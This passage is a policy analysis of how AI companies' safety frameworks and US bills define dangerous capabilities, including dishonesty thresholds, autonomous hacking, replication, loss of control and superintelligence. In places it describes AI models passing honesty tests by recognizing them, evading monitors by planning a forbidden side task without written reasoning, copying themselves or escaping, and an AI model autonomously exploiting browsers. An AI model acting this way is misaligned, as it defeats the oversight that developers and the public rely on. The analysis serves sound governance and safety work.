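xAI has changed its thresholds more. In a February draft, xAI (2025) left most of the numbers blank but suggested 15% on a virology test as an example, next to an average of 22.1% for expert virologists. Astra has since scored 55.8% on that test. In August, xAI (2025) adopted a different kind of threshold for loss of control. It would release a model only if the model's "dishonesty rate" was below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

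The number is precise, but it is hard to connect to losing control of an AI system. A model that lied on 49% of the questions would pass. So would a dangerous model that recognized the test and answered honestly, a problem xAI's document mentions. But a weak chatbot that went along with any prompt could fail. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". This seems right, since MASK tests whether a chatbot lies when someone pushes it to.

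At least one later model came close to the limit. LLM Stats' *MASK* gives Grok 4.1 Thinking a score of 0.510, without specifying whether this counts honest or dishonest answers. xAI's December framework (2025) kept the threshold word for word, but the version in effect from June 30 (xAI, 2026) dropped it. The new version names no benchmark or score, and leaves the final decision to "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". This lets xAI consider better evidence than MASK, but outsiders no longer have a threshold to check a model against.

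### When every model gets top marks

A saturated evaluation has the same problem as a criterion that everything meets. If all dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones get the top score, the likelihood ratio for that score is about 1.05, so it is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous. Most of Anthropic's automated autonomy tests were saturated by the time of Opus 4.6, and the company turned to a staff survey instead.

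OpenAI's card for Astra reports saturation in several areas. The company retired two of the tests it had used for the High level in cybersecurity and is considering retiring the hands-on and unpublished-protocol tests in biology. Astra also scored close to the maximum on an older test of software work for AI research. On ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI thinks this score may be too high because the model had seen some old flaws in training.

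Replacing a saturated test takes work, and the replacement may not last long. To get around the memory problem, OpenAI built a version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it found and used two unreported flaws along the way. OpenAI had also just added SRE-Bench, which tests the ability to analyze software without its source code, to its system cards. Astra already solved 99.2% of the challenges when given four tries at each.

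Once a test for ruling danger out is saturated, the developer must either find a harder test or decide without one.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4

Anthropic faced that choice in May 2025, before it released Claude Opus 4. Its weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy, as METR quotes it, required testing to show that a model's abilities were "sufficiently far below" the threshold for Anthropic to be confident in its existing safeguards, so a lack of proof that the model had crossed the threshold was not enough.

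In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons, some with help from Opus 4 and others with only the internet. The plans written with Opus 4's help scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic said it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore activated stricter safeguards, including filters aimed at weapons-related conversations and better protection of the model's weights against theft.

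Anthropic did not treat every threshold or model this way. It ruled out the next level of danger for Opus 4 and released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the old safeguards.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI applied the same standard to hacking while Astra was still in development. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

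Before it knew whether Astra met either condition, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to all of its work as an agent, and paused internal uses that didn't yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

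*Path to Astra* (2026) explains that by September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach Critical. The most important evidence was a hard demonstration in which experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a general goal, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that broke out of the browser's protections. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some usual defenses, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

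OpenAI's reading is the sensible one, since the threshold was meant to catch a model that can do this to a browser in two days. A company that wanted to avoid the designation could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems, and that the experts' request to adapt the attack was human intervention. Irregular, an outside security company, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because of the "cannot rule out" standard, the safeguards were already in place while OpenAI settled the question.

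### Does this standard make every alarm false?

If "rule out" is taken literally, nobody can ever rule anything out. Eighty-five failures are still consistent with a 3.5% success rate, and better tools might always reveal more capability. A small chatbot from 2020 would then trigger the safeguards along with Astra, so crossing the threshold would be no evidence that a model is dangerous (a likelihood ratio of 1). People would also stop paying attention to the threshold. In the discussion under *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, one participant argues that every red line people draw and then ignore makes the next one less useful.

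Ruling out a capability has to mean showing that it is sufficiently unlikely, and what counts as sufficient depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the cut-off is a 2% chance of danger. In the original example, the test would rule out the capability for a model it cleared, which has a 1.4% chance of being dangerous, but not for a model it flagged, which has a 33% chance. The 2020 chatbot would be far below the cut-off because it fails even the easy tests. OpenAI's August announcement gives no cut-off, so outsiders can't tell how much doubt was enough to trigger it.

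Companies have used this approach to rule out capability levels. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below Critical in biology because it scored below the warning level on all four current tests for Critical. It also concluded that Astra was below High in AI self-improvement. The Astra alarm proved correct within 25 days, though one correct alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms will be wrong.

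The biology alarms have been much harder to settle. OpenAI began treating models as High in biology in the summer of 2025, without definitive evidence that they could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. More than a year later, the company still described Astra's High rating as a precaution that further laboratory trials might overturn. Precautionary safeguards can therefore stay in place for a long time without anyone learning whether they were necessary, particularly when the decisive experiment is too dangerous to run.

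## Capability thresholds in company safety policies

A company has to specify a capability before it can rule it out, and companies that fear much the same disasters have described them very differently. Anthropic's current thresholds took effect in July 2026. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 wording when it assessed Astra in August, and xAI's latest policy dates from June 30. The table uses wording from Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks.

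| Threshold | Key words | Simplest system that meets them | Dangerous system that escapes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | A small chatbot that explains published papers, if the comparison is with no help at all | A model that helps trained biologists but is too technical for beginners | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
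| Anthropic: novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Nothing simple | A model that greatly speeds up a team that already has the expert | Same |
| Anthropic: sabotage | "highly relied on"; "extensive access to sensitive assets" | A mediocre coding agent with broad permissions, on a loose reading of "plausible" | An agent spreading across hacked computers that nobody relies on it to run | Same |
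| OpenAI: Critical hacking | "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Nothing simple | An agent that shuts down one power company using stolen passwords | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind: instrumental reasoning, level 1 | "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | A weak agent that nobody has tested | An agent that openly becomes too useful to switch off | An internal governance body |
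| Meta: Critical | "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Nothing simple | The second of two equally dangerous models | Company leaders |
| xAI: release decisions | "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" | Any system or none, since the words set no level | Any system or none | xAI |

Few of these thresholds are as easy to meet as "creates a copy of itself". Most name a catastrophic harm or combine several conditions, and no simple program meets every condition. But each added condition is another that a dangerous system can fail to meet, so it is much easier to find dangerous systems that these thresholds miss than trivial programs that meet them.

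A simple system can still meet a threshold because of the baseline chosen for comparison. OpenAI's High level for biology covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A small chatbot that summarizes papers published since then offers help that no 2021 tool could. Fixing the year is still a good idea, because if OpenAI compared each model with the one before, a long series of small improvements might never count as meaningful. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons doesn't include a baseline.

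A system can also fall outside a safety policy because the policy has no threshold for the relevant capability. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although the company called Mythos 5 its most capable model yet on cyber tasks. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* (2026), calls this omission "more than a little nuts, even if in practice it works out". It has mostly worked out so far because Anthropic limits direct access to the later Mythos 5.1 to vetted users.

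### How replication lost its threshold

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason for stronger safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on LessWrong, reconstructs the trigger as a success rate above 50% on tasks that take an expert two to eight hours and are steps toward full replication. Anthropic listed sample tasks in the policy but expected them to change. Readers therefore had to work out whether the threshold referred to the listed tasks or to the broader kind of task, and the discussion calls the language "obviously confusing".

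In a later test report, Anthropic used five tasks and required "a minimum 50% aggregate success rate", with at least one success in ten attempts at each task. If one success in ten is enough to count a task as solved, a model could reach the threshold with three successes in 50 attempts, one on each of three tasks. If the 50% refers to attempts, the model would need 25 successes.

In October 2024, Anthropic changed the trigger to a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic explains that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication abilities at the level it first considered didn't call for those safeguards. By February 2026, Anthropic's rewritten policy no longer had a replication threshold, and the announcement of the rewrite didn't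 mention the change.

In April 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into three: self-improvement, replication and long-range autonomy. Self-improvement remained a tracked category, with thresholds and required safeguards. Replication and long-range autonomy became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. A risk gets thresholds only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that its account of how replication would cause severe harm wasn't yet mature enough. The framework's potential response to replication is to make it a tracked category again, so OpenAI would have to write the threshold when it needed one.

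OpenAI's definition of replication also excludes agents that spread by hacking, as Palisade's did. It covers a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, gain resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories", and hacking is one of those capabilities. Palisade's agent might not reach the High level for hacking either, because its targets were weakly defended and that level refers to "reasonably hardened targets" or "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

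Some critics said in 2024 that Anthropic hadn't properly explained why the old level no longer required safeguards, and that the new policy left too much to later judgment. Anthropic's explanation is a good reason to raise the threshold, since a model that can do a few hours of programming isn't necessarily hard to stop, but it is a much weaker reason to have no threshold, especially after the UK AI Security Institute measured a steep rise in replication skills.

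In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that kept self-replication among the capabilities it covers. Crossing a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, while crossing a "red line", which marks intolerable risk, calls for a halt. In its first assessment under the framework, the laboratory placed most models below the yellow line for self-replication and some reasoning models above it. An early warning suits replication well because people still disagree about how dangerous replication is.

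### Anthropic's rewrite of its novel-weapons threshold

Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help threat actors" make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic gave a moderately resourced team with expert support as an example of a threat actor. The weapons had to be capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

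Since version 3.3, a model meets the threshold if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It must enable a well-resourced team to carry out the whole project, from designing the agent to releasing it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have needed.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 shows the old and new wording side by side and explains the vaguer terms in footnotes. A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs. "Otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The "small number" of specialists could be, for example, "hundreds", and the weapon's effects must be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

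These footnotes make the threshold easier to apply, particularly the 2023 baseline, which keeps the threshold from changing as AI tools become ordinary. But most of the footnotes only give examples, so two assessors who agree on everything about a model could still disagree about whether a skill held by 2,000 people is scarce enough.

The system card describes the change as a "clarification", while Anthropic's list of policy updates says it "revises" the threshold. Mowshowitz considers the new threshold "strictly harder" to reach and therefore a weakening of the policy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another critique on LessWrong, also describes the new threshold as harder to reach.

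The critics are right about the kind of help required. A model that cut a team's work from five years to one, but didn't replace the specialist the team needed, could have met the old wording but wouldn't meet the new one. But "strictly" is an overstatement, because the old wording required harm "far beyond" COVID-19 and the new one requires only "comparable" harm. A model that replaced the specialist needed to make a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 could meet the new wording without meeting the old.

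Anthropic defends the change by saying that its past arguments that a model didn't cross the old threshold would also work for the new one. If so, models Anthropic had already cleared would not cross the new threshold either. The critics worry about the opposite case, in which a future model could cross the old threshold but not the new one.

A threshold built around rare expertise could miss the more dangerous models if expertise isn't the main obstacle. Mowshowitz argues that there are many obstacles, and that a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has four stages, each with a 20% chance of success, so the whole project succeeds 0.16% of the time. A model that replaces the missing expert at one stage, and raises the chance there to 80%, makes the project four times as likely to succeed. A model that raises the chance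 at every stage to 40% makes the project 16 times as likely to succeed, but the threshold could miss that model because it doesn't replace an expert.

The new wording may well have decided whether Mythos 5 crossed the threshold. Anthropic judged that the model fell short, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the language of the old threshold. Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of the old threshold, which also required greater potential damage.

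The practical effect was smaller than it might seem because, as *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out, Anthropic introduced protections against novel weapons anyway. The post proposes warning levels between the two weapons thresholds, based on how far a model reduces each obstacle. These would fit the four-stage example better than waiting for a model to replace a specialist.

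Applying the threshold still takes a lot of judgment. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 only automated biology tests, reasoning that it was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which hadn't crossed the threshold. *Construct validity* objects that Opus 4.8 did better on two of the tests. On one measure of designing DNA to get past screening, it scored 0.457, against 0.088 for Mythos Preview, although it did much worse on another measure in the same test.

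Anthropic relied mainly on human experts to judge whether Mythos 5.1 reached the threshold. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short. But it estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons, and it found no sign that an outside organization had checked the conclusion. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's capabilities, because the human participants had an estimated two to ten times the model's resources.

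### The qualifiers in OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Critical level for hacking has the opposite problem to "creates a copy of itself", because it has so many qualifiers. But without "hardened", "real-world" and "critical", its wording could cover a program much like Mayhem. In 2016 Mayhem won a contest held by DARPA, the American military's research agency, by autonomously finding, exploiting and fixing flaws in software that the organizers had written for the contest.

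"Many" is the least useful of the qualifiers because it could mean five systems or 500, and because the number of systems is a poor guide to harm. One flaw in a popular phone's operating system could expose more people than flaws in 50 kinds of obscure factory equipment.

"Hardened" is also undefined, and the High level uses "reasonably hardened" without explaining the difference. What counts as hardened will change as defenders improve. That makes sense, because the harm a model can do depends on the defenses it faces, but it means that results from 2025 and 2027 can't be compared directly. Read literally, the Critical level also requires exploits "of all severity levels", so a model that found only the most serious flaws would not meet it.

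The phrase "without human intervention" would exclude an agent that pauses for a single approval. The second part of the level, which covers "novel strategies" against hardened targets, doesn't contain that phrase, so it would cover some of these agents. An agent that broke into one power company with stolen passwords and familiar methods would meet neither part, because it would need neither an unknown flaw nor a new strategy.

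That agent would probably still reach the High level, which covers automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets. OpenAI would then need safeguards before releasing it, but wouldn't have to halt its development. The harm from missing an agent at the Critical level therefore depends on how well the High safeguards work, including inside the company.

### Google DeepMind's levels depend on oversight

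Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels concern whether people could catch a model that worked against them. A model reaches level 1 if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches level 2 if the company still can't rule this out when people monitor the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

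Suppose a model can complete a forbidden side task unnoticed in 30% of attempts when nobody reads its reasoning, but in only 0.1% when a monitor reads it. The model could plausibly be at level 1 and below level 2. If the next version can plan the side task without writing anything down, the monitor no longer helps and the rate returns to 30%. That version could be at level 2, even though it is no better at the side task itself.

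This avoids most of the argument about whether a model "really" schemes, because the company only has to find out what its oversight would miss. It also ties the threshold closely to the decision, since a company needs new safeguards when the old ones stop working. The drawback is that the level describes a model and a monitor together, so a better monitor can move the same model down a level, and two companies with equally stealthy models could correctly report different levels. To compare them, an outsider would need to know how each company monitors its models.

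The levels also focus on hidden behavior, but a model could weaken human control openly, for instance if a company came to depend on it so heavily that nobody dared to turn it off. Anthropic's phrase "highly relied on" comes closer to describing that danger, though its sabotage threshold also requires the model to have some capacity for subterfuge.

### When a competitor changes the rules

Some clauses make a company's duties depend on what other companies have done. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta would stop developing such a model if it couldn't reduce the risk.

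The argument for "uniquely" is that holding back a model protects few people if anyone can already download an equally capable one. But if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would be unique. The comparison can also become outdated if the first company later adds safeguards or withdraws its model, because a second company that has published its weights can't take them back.

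OpenAI avoids part of this problem by comparing risks with what people could do without frontier AI, so a risk still counts as new even if a competitor's model already poses it. However, if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguard requirements. It must first confirm the release and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

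This clause is better than Meta's because the model keeps its High or Critical label and the public learns about the change. But "more protective than the competitor" is a low standard if the competitor has almost no protection, and the main condition is a judgment OpenAI makes about itself.

Anthropic has two commitments to delay models that cross its AI research threshold. The first applies if Anthropic has a clear lead. The second applies if every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it requires Anthropic to match or exceed their safety before continuing. Neither commitment applies if even one capable competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous situation. If Anthropic then justified going ahead mainly by comparing its risks with other developers' risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit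 Trust, which helps oversee the company, would both have to approve the risk report.

Anthropic can also pause when no commitment requires it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. That reason is much broader than any single threshold in its policy.

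### Why precise thresholds are hard to keep

The nonprofit SaferAI has given all these policies low marks. In July 2025 it scored Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. Later that year its researchers assessed twelve company policies against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The most common gaps included the lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and of capability thresholds for pausing development. The scores cover risk management as a whole, so they only roughly indicate how precise the definitions are. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and xAI's removal of its benchmark threshold.

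Anthropic had tried to be more precise in its first policy, which required new tests every three months. It later disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It had also replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tasks with ones it considered better, which the policy arguably didn't allow without an amendment. In 2024 it extended the testing interval to six months. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin between tests and thresholds, because evaluators couldn't yet predict abilities well enough to justify the number.

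Those rules were easy to check, but they concerned the testing process. The capability thresholds mattered more and were much harder to apply. Anthropic writes that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its biology studies settled little, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

As with Opus 4, Anthropic added safeguards in unclear cases. The ambiguity did more damage to another aim of the policy, which was to use a crossed threshold as evidence that other companies and governments should act too. A company that isn't sure its own model has crossed the threshold can't easily persuade its competitors. GovAI thinks it is better for Anthropic to be honest about such limits than to keep commitments it wouldn't follow, but worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

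Anthropic now asks developers for a strong overall argument that a model is safe, instead of a list of required tests and controls. This allows for better evidence, but Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and the yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether the officer's interpretations were right.

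## Definitions in American bills and laws

A company can rewrite its own thresholds, and several have. Changing a statute takes another vote of the legislature, and until then regulators and judges have to work with the existing wording. In the American texts of 2025 and 2026, what a definition covers depends heavily on whether "and" or "or" joins its conditions. A long list of conditions tends to let in trivial satisfiers if meeting any one is enough, and gives dangerous systems more ways to fall outside the definition if all must be met.

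### An ordinary bug as a loss of control

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and to hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release the model and would pay at least $1 million a day.

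The program would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes a "loss-of-control scenario". The bill defines such a scenario by seven alternatives, any one of which is enough. Some are alarming, such as a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". But the list also includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", one that "deviates from rules" set by its designers or operators, and one that operates beyond its intended scope.

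An office spam filter can meet the second of these. If its operator sets a rule that it must never block mail from the company's lawyers, and a bug makes it block some anyway, the filter has deviated from a rule. The filter is also an AI system under the bill, which defines the term as any "particular model, program, or tool within the field of artificial intelligence". A chatbot that answers in French after its operator told it to use English also qualifies.

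A lawyer could argue for a narrower reading based on the seventh alternative, which covers a system that "otherwise behaves in an unpredictable manner so as to be harmful to humanity". The word "otherwise" suggests that the first six alternatives also require harm to humanity. A judge might accept that argument, but a drafter who intended this requirement could have put it at the top of the list.

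This definition does less harm than it could, because S. 2938 does not require developers to report loss-of-control scenarios or pay fines for them. The definition only determines what government testers count. If they applied it literally, they would find a near-certain chance of an incident for every large model, since all large models eventually break some instruction. The figure would then not help distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

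Other parts of the incident definition have similar problems. The definition counts "a risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary as an incident, although a risk isn't an event. It also counts a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Read literally, the "and" requires erosion of all three, so the definition leaves out a system that severely damages the labor market but not civil liberties.

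The bill defines "scheming behavior" as behavior "to deceive human designers or operators", for instance by hiding capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight. A poker program that bluffs against its own programmer arguably meets this definition. The definition doesn't cover a model that lies to pensioners for a fraudster who operates it, though another part of the bill deals with some kinds of misuse.

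### Superintelligence with three conditions

S. 2938 takes the opposite approach to "artificial superintelligence", which must have all three of the following characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

1. It can enable software or a device to work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
2. It can enable software or a device to match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
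3. It can enable software or a device to "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change or improve itself without help, in ways that "could plausibly circumvent" human control, which poses substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

No simple program meets the second condition, so the definition has no obvious trivial satisfier. The third condition is weaker than it looks because it combines "potentially", "capacity" and "could plausibly" in one clause. Almost any coding agent that can edit its own scaffold would satisfy the first part of that condition, and only the wording about unprecedented risk would be hard to satisfy.

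Dangerous systems can fall outside the definition more easily. A model that outperforms every human hacker but is mediocre at most other things doesn't meet the second condition. A model that designs its successor without changing itself may not meet the third, even if the successor is much harder to control. Again the consequences are mild, because the bill doesn't ban superintelligence. It directs the program to help Congress judge whether superintelligence is coming and to propose options for dealing with it, including nationalization.

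### Superintelligence with one

A definition with the same defects would matter far more in a criminal law. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced a proposal for one on September 3, 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either of two kinds of system. The first matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment, for example by overthrowing the American government.

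The first definition resembles the second condition of S. 2938 with "most" changed to "a broad range of", and it doesn't specify which humans the AI should be compared with. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly meets it. The model far outscored expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, broke into a hardened browser in two days, and can finish software tasks that take a person a working week. If the comparison is with an average adult, models from 2023 arguably qualify too, since GPT-4 outscored most human candidates on many school and professional exams.

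The words "or tasks" could allow even simpler systems to meet the definition. A phone with apps for chess, arithmetic, translation and navigation outperforms most people at all four tasks. Whoever applies the definition has to decide whether four tasks are a broad range and whether the apps form one system.

The full bill, introduced on September 23, appears to be narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's first definition as a system that beats human cognitive performance in "most domains or tasks". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also use "exceeds" where the summary had "match or exceed". The word "most" excludes the phone. Whether the definition covers Astra is still arguable, because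 there is no agreed list of cognitive domains. A list made up mainly of office work would give a different answer from one that included raising a child.

If the final wording requires a system to exceed people, a million cheap copies of a model that only matches a good engineer would fall outside the first definition. Only the second would cover them, and only if a court treated the copies as one system. The second definition is also very hard to test, since only the catastrophe itself would show conclusively that a system meets it.

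### Six precursor traits

The bill also bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", so the narrower definition of superintelligence limits the ban less than it seems to. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the introduced bill, S. 5493. The bill lists six precursor characteristics, which are ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, inside or outside a company.

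The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others, according to Reason and Roll Call, are getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

Several of these have trivial satisfiers. A spam filter that learns from incoming mail modifies its own functions, and a poker program deceives humans. A script that tries a hundred training settings overnight and keeps the best one automates part of AI research. S. 2938 required a system to meet three conditions together, one of which was self-modification. In the Sanders bill, self-modification alone appears to be enough, and the ban covers possession, so it would also apply to the spam filter's owner. Prosecutors are unlikely to bring such a case, but a criminal law shouldn't depend on their judgment to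 exclude it.

Reason's stronger objection is that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would make existing frontier models illegal. When the sponsors introduced it, they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits. Reason also points out that "greatly" limits only "accelerate". METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled might or might not amount to great acceleration, but a system that automates research would meet the definition regardless of how much it speeds up progress.

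Supporters could reply that they mean to stop exactly these models, but that is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. It would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written rules, and then let companies continue under a charter. If every advanced model already has a banned trait, no advanced model could be chartered. The sponsors may expect the banned traits to be removed, since under the September summary the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But nobody knows how to remove a general model's ability to deceive people while keeping its ability to write a novel or play poker. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. A duty to investigate would suit such a broad trait much better than a ban.

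The penalties include up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer who suspects that a model might have one of the six traits and proceeds anyway could therefore risk these penalties before anyone has settled what the traits mean.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the earlier bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it.

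### All AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

The word "superintelligence" became less useful to drafters on September 29, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, when President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for AI in general. He had told the United Nations that week that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", Roll Call reports. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order doesn't change the legal definition of AI.

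A spam filter in a government office therefore counts as "Super Intelligence" under the agency's memos, but not under either bill. This conflict doesn't affect a statute that defines its terms, but it might make a grant condition, contract or voluntary pledge ambiguous if the word is left undefined. One reader could take it to mean a system that surpasses humanity, and another could take it to mean all software with some AI in it.

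### New York's original "safety incident"

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user".

Taken alone, those words cover nearly everything a chatbot does. A chatbot acts without a request when it volunteers a warning about consulting a doctor or ends with an offer of further help. So does a coding agent when it opens a file the user didn't mention.

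An event described by the clause counted only if it also gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, such as with a weapon of mass destruction. A polite offer of further help would not meet that condition. The definition relied almost entirely on this condition, stated at the top of the list, to exclude harmless events, so anyone judging a clause should check for such a condition before dismissing the clause as too broad.

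The drawback of this condition was that a developer could usually find an innocent explanation. If an agent copied itself to another machine once, the developer could blame a badly written prompt. The word "demonstrable" somewhat supported that argument, since it suggests that reasonable suspicion is not enough.

The 2025 bill also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. A training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which reportedly cost $5.6 million, would have just exceeded that threshold. But the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, so the clause covered a large company's own smaller distilled models but not a startup's distillation of another company's model.

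California's law and the federal FRONTIER Act have no clause like this. Both count the computing power a developer uses to train an existing model further, including by fine-tuning. A distilled model is usually a different network, so its developer could argue that the total shouldn't include the computing power used to train the larger model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended law largely follows California's, including its term "critical safety incident", and drops the clause about unrequested behavior. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline, compared with 15 days in California.

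### Injury as the test in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury". Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The injury condition excludes the spam filter and the chatbot that answers in French. It also excludes a model that escapes from its developer, copies itself to 10,000 computers and resists every attempt to remove it, if nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion. People most want early warning of situations like this, while someone could still intervene.

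The same condition also lets in trivial cases, since any bodily injury is enough. If a frontier model controls a delivery robot, and the robot ignores a command and bruises somebody's ankle, the developer arguably has to report a loss of control. Injury is a poor proxy for danger here because it depends mostly on what the system was connected to.

A fourth kind of incident, which doesn't require injury, partly fills the gap. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that escapes without deceiving anyone, perhaps because it wasn't monitored, doesn't qualify.

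### Loss of control without a definition

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* in July 2026, and the bill copies much of this structure. The third kind of incident in its list is "Loss of control of such model". The bill doesn't require an injury for this kind of incident, and it doesn't define loss of control.

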